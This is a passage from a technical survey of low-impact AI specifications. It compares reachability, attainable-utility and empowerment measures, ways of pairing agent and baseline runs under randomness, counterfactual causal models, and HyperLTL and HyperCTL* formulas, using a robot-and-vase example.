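where φ is the harm and do(X ← ⊥) means that X is suppressed. If two agents would each have caused the harm without the other, suppressing either one changes nothing, so both have an effect of zero. The definition therefore also allows for suppressing a whole group at once.

### What happens and what is possible

Locking the vase away leaves it whole, so the plain distance from the starting state is 0, but nobody can ever put flowers in it again. To count this as an impact, a measure has to depend on what could still happen as well as what does happen.

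Skalse and Abate count avoiding side effects among their modal tasks, which they base on the philosophical distinction between categorical and modal facts. A categorical fact concerns what is actually the case, such as the fact that nothing travels faster than light, while a modal fact concerns what is possible or necessary, such as the fact that nothing can travel faster than light. Ordinary reward functions depend on categorical facts. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function R◇(s, a, τ) of the state s, the action a, and the transition function τ, which gives the probabilities of all possible moves.

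This definition also covers some comparisons that don't involve abilities. With the stepwise baseline, for example, τ determines both what follows from the agent's action and what would have followed from doing nothing. An inaction baseline requires the consequences of one alternative policy, chosen in advance, while a statement about what the agent *could* do ranges over all policies.

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

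R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ = 1, R(x; y) is the highest probability with which any policy ever gets from x to y. They compare three deviation measures:

- Unreachability: d_UR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)
- Relative reachability: d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)
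- Attainable utility: d_AU(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|ℛ|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

S is the set of all states and ℛ is a set of reward functions. Vᵣ(s) is the highest discounted total of reward r that any policy could collect from s. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Relative reachability measures how many states are harder to reach from the actual state than from the baseline state. Attainable utility, which comes from work by Turner and colleagues, makes a similar comparison for many possible goals.

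In the vase world with γᵣ = 1, the robot can reach all four states from the edge or the middle, including the broken state if it waits long enough. From the cupboard it can reach only the cupboard. Relative to the starting state, moving the vase to the middle therefore has a relative reachability deviation of 0. Locking it in the cupboard makes three of the four states unreachable, so the deviation is 3/4. Breaking the vase also has a deviation of 3/4.

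With the inaction baseline, the result again depends on the baseline run. If the vase survives in that run, locking it away still has a deviation of 3/4. If the vase breaks in that run, the deviation falls to 1/4, because the broken state is the only one that the baseline could reach and the robot cannot. Counting reachable states would not be equivalent, because a locked-away vase and a broken vase each leave one reachable state, but not the same one. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that penalties for lost control in general might miss the replacement of one object by another.

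### Why abilities add a layer

A requirement about abilities depends on more than the runs of the agent and the baseline. For example, a second world could be identical to the vase world except that the cupboard has a key. If the robot locks the vase away and then waits forever, it never uses the key, so its runs and their probabilities are the same in both worlds, as are those of the baseline. Any condition on these runs therefore holds in both worlds or in neither. But the relative reachability deviation from the starting state is 3/4 without the key and 0 with it.

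The requirement becomes a hyperproperty again if it is stated over a larger set of runs, which contains every run possible under any policy and marks the ones the agent produces. In a deterministic world, "the robot could still reach s" then means that some run in the set passes through the robot's current state and later reaches s. If outcomes depend on chance, such a run shows only that the probability of reaching s is above zero, so the states must also record the probabilities and distinguish the robot's choices from the effects of the wind.

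If the world model is fixed, one can instead calculate the abilities of every state beforehand. With the starting state as the baseline and a tolerance of 1/2, the relative reachability requirement becomes "never enter the cupboard and never break the vase", which is a trace property. The list of forbidden states is valid only for that world, much like Skalse and Abate's equivalent rewards. Skalse and Abate also point out that linear temporal logic can describe only what actually happens, while computation tree logic can express many statements about what could happen.

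Ability-based measures also differ in when they take averages. Naiff and Goel write the attainable-utility penalty in terms of Q*(s, a), the highest expected reward achievable after taking action a in state s. Suppose the only reward is for getting the vase to the middle, and ignore discounting. After either dusting or waiting, the robot can still earn this reward half of the time, so both actions have a Q-value of 1/2 and the difference is 0. Comparing the resulting states instead gives a difference of 1 whenever the vase breaks in one outcome but not in the other. The Q-value version averages over chance before comparing, so it needs only the agent's own run and the world model.

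The future-tasks measure, a later variant of relative reachability, compares the agent with the baseline before averaging over outcomes. For each state, Naiff and Goel's version uses the later of the times at which the agent and the baseline could have reached it. The measure is equivalent to relative reachability in a deterministic world. In a random world, the average of the later time depends on how the agent's outcomes are paired with the baseline's, even though both times are already hypothetical.

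### Recent measures

Several recent definitions compare abilities at two moments of one run. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky actions by AI agents that use software tools, starts from the classical definition, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. This test checks for unreachability with the previous state as the baseline, but *POLAR* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a graded score.

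In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) extends attainable utility to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. His penalty is the average change in the expected value of several auxiliary goals, compared with inaction. He defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is what the agent believed before it acted. One auxiliary goal has the value 1 if the off switch would work when a human used it, and 0 otherwise. This is a modal fact, since the human may never use the switch.

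The abilities can also belong to people rather than to the agent. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider many goals that a person might have and estimate the discounted probability C of attaining each. A person's power is then log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the goals, where ζ > 1 favours reliable options. If a person had the robot's four actions and one possible goal for each state, power at the edge would be about log₂ 4 = 2 bits with very little discounting, and 0 bits once the vase was in the cupboard. Heitzig and Potham model what a person would do in pursuit of each goal instead of assuming optimal behaviour, so an option that the person wouldn't know how to use adds little. They use no baseline, because their AI prefers states in which people have more power.

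An older measure of this kind is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about future states. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that empowerment can conflict with capability-based power. An assistant that maximizes empowerment may give a person broad influence over irrelevant details instead of the means to attain every goal they might have.

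In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study assistants that help one person at a bystander's expense. They found this in 27–96% of randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions. They compare the bystander's expected empowerment under the trained assistant with the bystander's expected empowerment under a reference assistant. They calculate empowerment from the actions the bystander actually takes rather than the best possible ones, so a bystander who always waits has none, whatever options are available. Despite its name, the measure compares two probability distributions over what happens.

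*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, combines both kinds of comparison. It counts an action as having side effects if the action gives a designated part of the outside world a different probability distribution from doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost. In the vase world, dusting has no side effects because it gives the same distribution as waiting. Moving the vase changes the distribution but has no side effects either, because the robot can move it back. Locking the vase away does have side effects, because it changes the distribution and the robot cannot freely reverse the change within the limits.

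The table sorts the measures by what they compare.

| What the measure compares | What one needs to check it | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| One run and a list of permitted changes | each run alone | *Task Success Is Not Enough* |
| Two moments of one run | each run alone | starting state with plain distance |
| Two runs | pairs of runs | inaction or stepwise inaction with plain distance; Li and colleagues; *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* |
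| Two probability distributions | probabilities under two policies | Armstrong and Levinstein; *HANSARD*; Yang and colleagues |
| Abilities along one run | each run, and what other policies could achieve from its states | starting state with unreachability, relative reachability or attainable utility; stepwise attainable utility with Q-values; *POLAR*; Nayebi |
| Abilities in the states of two runs | pairs of runs, and what other policies could achieve from their states | inaction or stepwise inaction with unreachability, relative reachability or attainable utility; future tasks |
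| People's abilities in one state, without a baseline | a model of what people could achieve from each state | Heitzig and Potham; both measures in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues |
| Two probability distributions, and the ability to reverse a change | probabilities after two actions, and what the agent could undo | *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* |

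## When the world is random, which baseline run is compared with which agent run?

In our running example, a gust comes from the left or the right and breaks the vase if it stands on that side. Doing nothing therefore has two possible runs, and so does moving the vase to the right shelf. We can measure how far moving deviates from doing nothing in three ways. Independent pairing draws a separate gust for each run and compares the results. A comparison of probabilities uses only how often the vase breaks under each action. Shared-randomness pairing compares the runs of the two actions under the same gust.

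The table applies all three to the plain distance, which is 1 if the vase is broken in only one of the two worlds and 0 otherwise. It includes a robot that smashes the vase whatever the wind does.

| Robot's action | Probability that the vase breaks | Independent pairing | Comparison of probabilities | Shared-randomness pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the vase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
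| Dust | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Smash the vase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### What each reading misses

Let p be the probability that the vase breaks under the agent's action, and q the probability under the baseline. If the runs are paired independently, their outcomes differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If q = 1/2, this is 1/2 for every p, so the measure gives the same value whether the agent smashes the vase or leaves it alone.

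Other values of q can be worse. If the vase would break with probability 0.9 when left alone, two separate runs of doing nothing differ with probability 0.18, but a run of smashing the vase differs from a run of doing nothing with probability only 0.1. A requirement with a tolerance of 0.15 would therefore forbid the robot to do nothing and allow it to smash the vase.

Running two copies of a random model side by side pairs their runs independently, so it is easy to adopt independent pairing by accident. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends the logic HyperPCTL to MDPs. HyperPCTL combines copies in this way, multiplying the probabilities of their steps, although its formulas can also compare probabilities between policies.

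One can try to correct independent pairing by subtracting the variation within each policy. The correction takes twice the probability that an agent run differs from a baseline run, then subtracts the probability that two agent runs differ and the probability that two baseline runs differ. This gives 2(p − q)², so the corrected measure depends only on the difference between the two probabilities.

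Comparing probabilities with |p − q| gives sensible results for doing nothing, dusting and smashing. But it gives 0 for moving the vase, even though moving it reverses the outcome every time. The robot saves each vase that would have broken and breaks each one that would have survived.

This result depends on what counts as an outcome. With more than two outcomes, a common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability. If an outcome includes both the condition of the vase and the direction of the gust, "broken by a gust from the left" has probability 0.5 under doing nothing and 0 under moving. The total variation distance is then 1 for moving and still 0.05 for dusting, the same values as with shared randomness.

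Shared-randomness pairing detects the reversal directly. However, it assigns a larger deviation to moving the vase than to smashing it, because it counts rescued vases as well as broken ones. An owner who objects only to changes for the worse could use a harm rate like that of Li and colleagues, which is 0.5 for both actions.

Shared-randomness pairing also takes no account of what anyone could have foreseen. Suppose a robot calls heads in a coin toss where its owner would have called tails. If the call doesn't affect the coin, the outcome of the bet always differs between the paired runs, so the deviation is 1. Yet the robot has not changed the owner's chances of winning, and nobody could have known beforehand which call was better.

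### What the MDP leaves open

An MDP specifies the probability of each outcome under each action, which is enough for independent pairing and for comparing probabilities. Shared-randomness pairing also requires the joint probabilities of outcomes under different actions, which an MDP doesn't specify.

To see how much this leaves open, let x be the probability that the vase would break under both the agent's action and the baseline. The vase then breaks only under the agent's action with probability p − x, and only under the baseline with probability q − x. The outcomes therefore differ with probability

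p + q − 2x, where max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(p, q).

For moving, p = q = 0.5, so x can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of disagreement falls from 1 to 0 as x rises. For dusting, p = 0.55 and q = 0.5, so x can be anything from 0.05 to 0.5, and the probability of disagreement falls from 0.95 to 0.05. For doing nothing, the probability is exactly 0, because doing nothing is compared with itself, and the same action in the same state under the same chance events must have the same result.

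The lower end of the range is always |p − q|, so comparing probabilities gives the smallest deviation that any way of pairing the runs could give. When there are more than two outcomes, the total variation distance gives this minimum. An agent that fails a comparison of probabilities would also fail the shared-randomness requirement with the same tolerance, but an agent that passes the comparison may still fail the requirement.

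Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes. Outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another. To generate an outcome for either action, one can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments with these lengths, draw a random point, and see which segment it falls in.

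Suppose the first action led to outcome 2, so the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same point gives outcome 3 under the second action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. Both orders match all the probabilities in the MDP, but they imply different outcomes had the second action been taken.

As with the two treatments that Li and colleagues compare, no experiment can decide between the two orders. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. Knowledge of the mechanism can help. We know that moving the vase reverses the outcome because we know that the gust comes from one side and that the robot doesn't influence it.

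### Structural causal models and the Gumbel-max construction

A structural causal model (SCM) can hold this extra knowledge. It writes each next state as a deterministic function of the current state, the action and a separate noise variable:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ).

All the chance is in the noise Uₜ, whose distribution doesn't depend on the policy. Shared-randomness pairing changes the policy but keeps the noise the same. In the vase example, the noise consists of the direction of the gust and a one-in-ten draw that decides whether a dusting robot would drop the vase.

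We can also use an SCM to work out how a run that has already taken place would have gone if the robot had acted differently. Suppose the robot moved the vase to the right shelf and the vase broke. We first infer from this that the gust, which is the noise in this example, came from the right. We then replace the robot's action with doing nothing and compute the result under the same noise. The vase would have stayed on the left shelf and survived.

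If nobody knows the mechanism, one has to assume one. Oberst and Sontag propose the Gumbel-max SCM, which can be built from any MDP with finitely many states. For each possible next state j, one draws a number uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), which follows what is known as a Gumbel distribution. The next state is the one with the highest value of

log P(s, a, j) + gⱼ.

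This reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities exactly. We can find out what another action would have led to by keeping all the gⱼ and changing only the probabilities.

Oberst and Sontag justify this choice with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and let p and p′ be the probabilities under the actual and the alternative action. The outcome could have been j instead only if

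p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ,

so the alternative action must raise the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. This rules out the first of the two orders above, in which the outcome changes from 2 to 3 although the second action makes 3 less likely and leaves the probability of 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag prove that the Gumbel-max SCM is always counterfactually stable.

However, the vase example violates this condition. If the states record only whether the vase is broken, moving and doing nothing each lead to a broken vase with probability 0.5. The same numbers gⱼ then always select the same outcome for both actions, so Gumbel-max gives a disagreement of 0, although the true value is 1.

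If the states also record the shelf, doing nothing leads to "broken on the left" or "intact on the left", and moving leads to "broken on the right" or "intact on the right". The two actions share no possible next state, so their outcomes depend on separate draws of gⱼ, and the disagreement is 0.5. Adding the direction of the gust to the final states doesn't change this.

More generally, Oberst and Sontag prove that for a single random step with a yes-or-no outcome, counterfactual stability allows the outcome to change in only one direction, a property they call monotonicity. The probability that the two runs disagree is then |p − q|, the same result as comparing probabilities. If the two actions have no next state in common, Gumbel-max is equivalent to independent pairing. So in both versions of the vase model, Gumbel-max gives the same result as one of the other two readings instead of the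 one we wanted.

A modeler who knows how the wind works can avoid the problem by setting the gust's direction at random before the robot acts and hiding it from the robot. Both runs then have the same gust in their history. Once the gust is fixed, moving and doing nothing each have only one possible outcome, so the disagreement is 1 under any SCM. Dusting also gets its true value of 0.05 under any SCM, because doing nothing has only one possible outcome for each gust direction. However, somebody has to identify the chance events that the robot doesn't affect.

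One can also pair runs by similarity, without using noise. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) extends David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which considers the possible runs most similar to the actual one. The difficulty then lies in defining similarity, since one would have to decide whether a run with the same wind is closer to the actual run than a run with the same damage.

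### A temporal logic with counterfactuals

Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, use the Gumbel-max SCM to define a logic called PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic). Its formulas state conditions on how a run unfolds within a limited number of steps, and on the probability that such a condition holds. Its main operator is

I@t.P≥p(φ),

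which means that condition φ would hold with probability at least p if the change I had been made t steps ago. The change is usually a switch to a different policy.

If t = 0, the operator describes what will happen if we switch policies now. This is called an intervention, and the answer depends only on the MDP. If t is positive, the operator describes a counterfactual, and the answer uses the noise inferred from the observed run. A counterfactual can also extend past the end of that run, with fresh noise for the later steps, which matters for delayed effects. In an example by Kazemi and Paoletti, a robot avoids all obstacles during the observed period and would also have done so under another policy, but the two policies leave it in different positions, with different risks of a later collision.

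Another operator, Δ, measures a causal effect as the probability of φ under one policy minus its probability under another. With t = 0, Δ for the vase breaking is 0 if the robot moves the vase and 0.05 if it dusts. With a positive t, Δ concerns one particular run. Suppose again that the robot moved the vase and the vase broke. The effect of moving it compared with doing nothing is 0 according to Gumbel-max if the states record only the vase's condition, and 0.5 if they also record the shelf. Under the true mechanism, the effect is 1.

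A shared-randomness requirement needs one operator inside another, for example

P≤ε( F[T,T] ( broken ∧ I@T.P>1/2( ¬F[T,T] broken ) ) ),

where F[T,T] means "exactly T steps later" and I switches to the baseline policy. In words, the probability is at most ε that the run ends with a broken vase that would probably have been intact under the baseline. The language of PCFTL permits this formula, but Kazemi and Paoletti exclude nested counterfactuals from their checking procedure because they would need too many samples. They also note that existing logics for probabilistic hyperproperties cover the interventions in PCFTL but not the counterfactuals.

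Kazemi and Paoletti's first experiment uses a robot on a 4 × 4 grid that has to reach a goal within 10 steps and avoid an unsafe region. With probability 0.1, the robot takes a random action other than the one its policy selects. They observed runs of a deliberately poor policy and computed what would have happened under an optimal one, repeating this 1,000 times with 100 runs each. The optimal policy would have succeeded more often, and switching to it one step later would have helped less.

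Oberst and Sontag compared these counterfactual results with direct simulations of the optimal policy and found the two distributions indistinguishable. This shows that the inference works as intended, but it isn't evidence for the Gumbel-max mechanism, because a model with the wrong pairing would pass the same check. They prove that for any SCM that matches the MDP, counterfactual results averaged over the observed runs equal the expected result of the new policy.

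The second experiment uses four tasks on 6 × 6 grids from the MiniGrid library, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Kazemi and Paoletti trained one neural network policy for 10 million steps and another for only 200, then tested whether each would complete the task within 50 steps with probability at least 0.9. In all four tasks, the well-trained policy passed and the undertrained one failed, whether the switch happened at the start or 10 steps later. No check needed more than 125 simulated runs. Because the policies differ so much, the results probably depend little on the choice of SCM.

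### Bounds over all compatible causal models

One can compute the range of answers over all mechanisms that match the MDP instead of assuming one mechanism. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this by treating each noise value as a complete list of what would happen under every action in every state.

If we record only the vase's condition, such a list says whether the vase breaks under doing nothing, moving and dusting, so there are 2³ = 8 possible lists. The true mechanism uses three of them:

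| Do nothing | Move | Dust | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks | survives | breaks | 0.5 |
| survives | breaks | breaks | 0.05 |
| survives | breaks | survives | 0.45 |

Many other distributions over the eight lists give the same probability of breakage for each action. For an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions, the number of lists is |S| to the power |S| × |A|, so a direct search for the extremes soon becomes impractical. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same answer. Suppose an outcome with probability P_obs occurred, and a different state-action pair would lead to some outcome with probability P. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

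max(0, (P − (1 − P_obs)) / P_obs) and min(1, P / P_obs).

For example, suppose the robot did nothing and the vase broke. Then P_obs = 0.5, and P = 0.55 for breakage under dusting, so the probability that the vase would also have broken under dusting is between 0.1 and 1. If the vase survived instead, the probability that it would have broken under dusting has the same range. Averaging over the two cases gives the earlier range of 0.05 to 0.95 for the disagreement.

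Such wide ranges are of little use over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that was observed can't become less likely in the counterfactual world, and one that could have occurred but didn't can't become more likely. They introduce it because, in a small example, Gumbel-max raises the counterfactual probability of a state from 0.6 to 0.65, although the observation gives no reason to do so.

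Both assumptions are false for moving the vase. If the states record only the vase's condition, counterfactual stability reduces the range for the disagreement from 0–1 to 0, which excludes the true value. If the states also record the shelf, neither assumption narrows the 0–1 range. Lally and colleagues let users drop the assumptions where an expert judges them inapplicable, and give formulas for that case.

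Lally and colleagues tested the method on two grid navigation tasks, a model of sepsis treatment, and an aircraft control problem. The average width of the ranges depended mainly on how random the environment was. Adding both assumptions reduced it from 0.100 to 0.082 in a grid world where moves usually succeeded, and from 0.646 to 0.552 in a more random version. They conclude from such small reductions that the assumptions are not overly restrictive. But the average width cannot show whether a particular range still contains the true value, and in the vase example the range does not.

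They also used the ranges to find policies with the best guaranteed counterfactual reward, and compared these with policies based on Gumbel-max. In the more random grid world, the worst-case reward averaged −81 for their policies and −230 for the Gumbel-max policies. In the sepsis model, it averaged 1,660 for theirs and −85 for the Gumbel-max policies. The comparison shows how much can depend on a mechanism that nobody can test, although it favors their method, which optimizes for the worst case.

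All these calculations assume that the MDP's probabilities are exactly right. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the method to probabilities estimated from data. Each transition has an interval of possible probabilities, and the bounds cover every MDP within the intervals and every SCM that matches one of those MDPs and satisfies the same two assumptions. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence. Lally and colleagues estimate the intervals assuming they know which transitions are possible, but these can also be inferred from the data, given a lower bound on the smallest transition probability. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the actions and the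 outcomes.

One experiment separates uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty about the mechanism. In the less random grid world, the true expected reward of the policy under study was 333. The average counterfactual bounds were 183 and 398 with an MDP learned from 10,000 simulated runs, 241 and 389 with one learned from a million runs, and 249 and 387 with the exact MDP. More data brought the bounds close to those for the exact MDP, but even unlimited data would leave a gap of 138 between the lower and upper bounds, because that gap comes from not knowing the mechanism.

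The same paper describes a search for the smallest number of actions that an agent would have had to change to guarantee a better expected result. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, and changing two would have brought the robot to the goal in over 60% of cases. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed. For low impact, a similar search could identify which of an agent's actions account for a deviation, without relying on one assumed mechanism.

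These bounds could also support a cautious low-impact requirement that the largest deviation under any compatible mechanism stay below the tolerance. This might work well in a nearly deterministic world. For dusting, however, the largest possible deviation is 0.95, while the true one is 0.05, so the requirement would reject an almost harmless action unless the modeler added knowledge about the wind.

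### Which reading should a low-impact requirement use?

Independent pairing is a poor choice because an agent that does nothing can fail it. Its main advantage is that a tester can use it in the real world, where no gust repeats exactly. But the tester can also use the same trials to estimate p and q and compare them directly.

Shared-randomness pairing is closest to the usual meaning of low impact, which is little change from the world that would have come about otherwise. It also resembles a legal test that Oberst and Sontag mention, in which a patient who accuses a doctor of malpractice has to show that there would have been no injury "but for" the doctor's substandard care. If the robot moves a vase into the path of the gust, its owner can fairly say that the vase would have survived but for the robot, even if the robot would have saved the vase in a different wind.

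Pairing runs can also reveal errors that don't show up in averages. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 sepsis patients and trained a treatment policy on records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the existing one, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimates were just as optimistic on average, but they identified the individual patients who had died and would supposedly have lived under the new policy, about 10% of the total. The full record of one such patient showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

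The main objection to shared-randomness pairing is that small actions can have large, unpredictable effects. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a voter whose breakfast decides an election. Similarly, if tiny disturbances can change the weather, almost anything a robot does will eventually change which days are rainy. Next year's weather in the two worlds would then be nearly unrelated, as with independent pairing, and every robot would exceed a strict tolerance.

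It can also be unclear which chance events are the same in both worlds. The SCMs above attach noise to time steps, so if a robot delays a dice roll by one step, the roll uses different noise and may have a different result. An SCM could instead attach the noise to the dice, and then the delay would not change the result.

Comparing probabilities avoids both problems. The agent is responsible only for changes in the odds, which are all that an agent with an accurate world model can foresee. This approach also fits the guaranteed-safe scheme without changes, because the deviation D(π, π₀, m) can be computed from an MDP. With shared randomness, D has no definite value unless the world model m is an SCM or already includes the relevant chance events in its states. However, comparing probabilities permits reversals like moving the vase, and it also permits the behavior of the robot from the first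 section, which tosses a coin to decide whether to save a vase or break it.

A reasonable compromise is to compare probabilities separately for each set of circumstances that matters and that the agent cannot influence. In the vase example, the circumstance is the direction of the gust. If the gust comes from the left, the vase breaks with probability 1 when the robot does nothing and 0 when it moves the vase. These probabilities are swapped if the gust comes from the right. The average difference is 1 for moving and 0.05 for dusting. If the list of circumstances omits the fine details of the weather, a robot isn't blamed for storms that nobody could have predicted. The list is therefore part of the specification, and changing it can change whether the same robot meets the requirement.

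The choice among the three readings matters much less for rare catastrophes. Suppose a disaster has probability p = 0.001 under the baseline and q = 0.002 under the agent's policy. Comparing the probabilities gives a deviation of 0.001, independent pairing gives just under 0.003, and shared randomness gives between 0.001 and 0.003, whatever the mechanism. Keeping p + q below ε therefore meets the tolerance under all three readings, and checking this requires only the MDP.

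## How is the requirement written in temporal logic?

A temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on how events unfold over time. Each formula has one exact meaning, so a program can check it against a world model. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. Its formulas start from labels on states, such as "broken", and combine them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if, then) and a few operators for time:

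- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.
- φ W ψ: like φ U ψ, except that ψ may never happen, in which case φ holds forever.

For example, G ¬broken means that the vase never breaks. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so every LTL formula expresses a trace property and cannot express low impact in every world. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) notes that QPTL, which extends LTL to capture all regular trace properties, cannot compare several runs either.

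Computation tree logic (CTL) and its extension CTL* describe a whole tree of possible futures, but nesting their path quantifiers does not let a formula compare two paths. A φ means that φ holds on every path from the current state, and E φ means that it holds on at least one. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) shows that in A A φ, the outer A picks a path p, the inner A picks a path p′ from the first state of p, and φ then describes only p′ and cannot refer to p.

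Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces A and E with probability bounds. For example, P≤0.52(F broken) means that the vase breaks with probability at most 0.52. The limit is a fixed number, so someone has to calculate the baseline probability for each new world before writing the formula. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) describes a similar problem in stating that a cause makes its effect more likely. A formula that doesn't name the starting states can compare probabilities only within each starting state, not between two.

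### HyperLTL: naming two runs

Clarkson and colleagues introduced HyperLTL, which adds names for runs to LTL. A formula begins with quantifiers such as ∀π ("for every run π") or ∃π ("there is a run π"). The rest is an LTL formula in which every label carries the name of a run, so broken_π is true if the vase is broken at the current step of π. Time advances on all the named runs together.

To write a low-impact requirement, we assume a world model that contains every possible move and whose states record the last action and the latest outside event. The label "own" marks a state that the robot entered by following its policy, and "idle" marks a state that it entered by doing nothing. The starting state has both labels. Let O be the outside events, such as the wind, and V the protected variables, such as the condition of the vase. We write V_π = V_π′ if the two runs agree on all of V at the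 current step. The requirement is then:

∀π. ∀π′. ( G own_π ∧ G idle_π′ ∧ G(O_π = O_π′) ) → G(V_π = V_π′)

The formula compares any run in which the robot follows its policy with any run in which it always does nothing. It requires that if the outside events are the same throughout both runs, the protected variables are too.

In our running example, a robot that does nothing satisfies this formula, but one that moves the vase violates it. A robot that dusts also violates it, because it can drop a vase that would have survived. HyperLTL has no probabilities, so this counts as a violation even though it happens in only one in ten such cases.

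As with the cheating engine software, a later difference in outside events should not excuse earlier damage, so it is better to replace everything about O and V with

(V_π = V_π′) W (O_π ≠ O_π′),

which requires the protected variables to agree until the outside events first differ. The two versions are equivalent if runs with the same events so far can always continue with the same events, as they can when the robot has no influence on them.

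The same operator can express permission. Clarkson and colleagues translate a security rule that keeps a secret until a release condition becomes true. For a robot that may move a vase once its owner has agreed, the corresponding condition is

(V_π = V_π′) W (O_π ≠ O_π′ ∨ agreed_π).

After the owner agrees, this formula no longer protects anything in V, so the robot could also smash the vase. A better specification puts only the vase's position in this formula and protects its condition with a separate formula.

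The one-way matching discussed earlier has the form ∀π. ∃π′ because every agent run needs only some similar baseline run. Clarkson and colleagues write noninference, the security rule with dummy inputs, in the same form. If the robot's actions are the secret inputs and "do nothing" is the dummy input, the noninference formula is a weak low-impact formula.

HyperLTL can also limit influence by counting distinct outcomes. To ensure that a deterministic program leaks at most n bits of a uniformly distributed secret, Clarkson and colleagues forbid any 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public inputs and pairwise different public outputs. In a deterministic world with fixed outside events, the same formula ensures that a robot can steer the protected variables in at most 2ⁿ different ways, which limits its empowerment to n bits. Conversely, a formula that begins with ∃π₁. ∃π₂. ∃π₃. ∃π₄ and requires four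 different outcomes can guarantee a person at least two bits of empowerment. Each additional bit doubles the number of quantifiers.

### HyperCTL*: runs that branch off later

In HyperLTL, all quantifiers come at the beginning of the formula, so every run begins in the initial state. HyperCTL*, from the same paper, allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula. A quantifier inside G picks a run that branches off at the current step. Clarkson and colleagues define it to branch from the most recently quantified run still in scope.

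This rule is exactly right for the stepwise inaction baseline, which branches off from the agent's run at every step:

∀π. G own_π → G ∀π′. ( X(idle_π′ ∧ O_π = O_π′) → X(V_π = V_π′) )

The requirement is that, at every step of the robot's run, if the robot did nothing for just the next step and the outside events were the same, the protected variables would also be the same.

To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues let both runs continue with inaction, and HyperCTL* can express this too:

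∀π. G own_π → G ∀ρ. ∀ρ′. ( ( X own_ρ ∧ XX G idle_ρ ∧ X G idle_ρ′ ∧ X G(O_ρ = O_ρ′) ) → G(V_ρ = V_ρ′) )

In ρ, the robot takes its next action and then does nothing, while in ρ′ it does nothing from the start. ρ′ branches from ρ before the robot acts, so both begin in the robot's current state. If the next action is to put a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase later breaks in ρ but not in ρ′.

The rule causes trouble for abilities. Suppose we want to require that whatever could still be reached in the baseline run can still be reached in the agent's run. A natural attempt is

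∀π. ∀π′. ( G own_π ∧ G idle_π′ ∧ G(O_π = O_π′) ) → G ⋀ₛ ( (∃ρ′. F s_ρ′) → (∃ρ. F s_ρ) ),

where ⋀ₛ means "for every state s". We want ρ′ to branch from the baseline run π′ and ρ from the agent's run π. But π′ is the most recently quantified path in both places, so both branch from π′. The formula compares the baseline with itself, and every robot satisfies it. Changing the order of π and π′ only makes it compare the agent's run with itself.

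Unreachability avoids this problem because it requires only one branch. If we quantify the baseline run first and the agent's run second, we can replace the last part with

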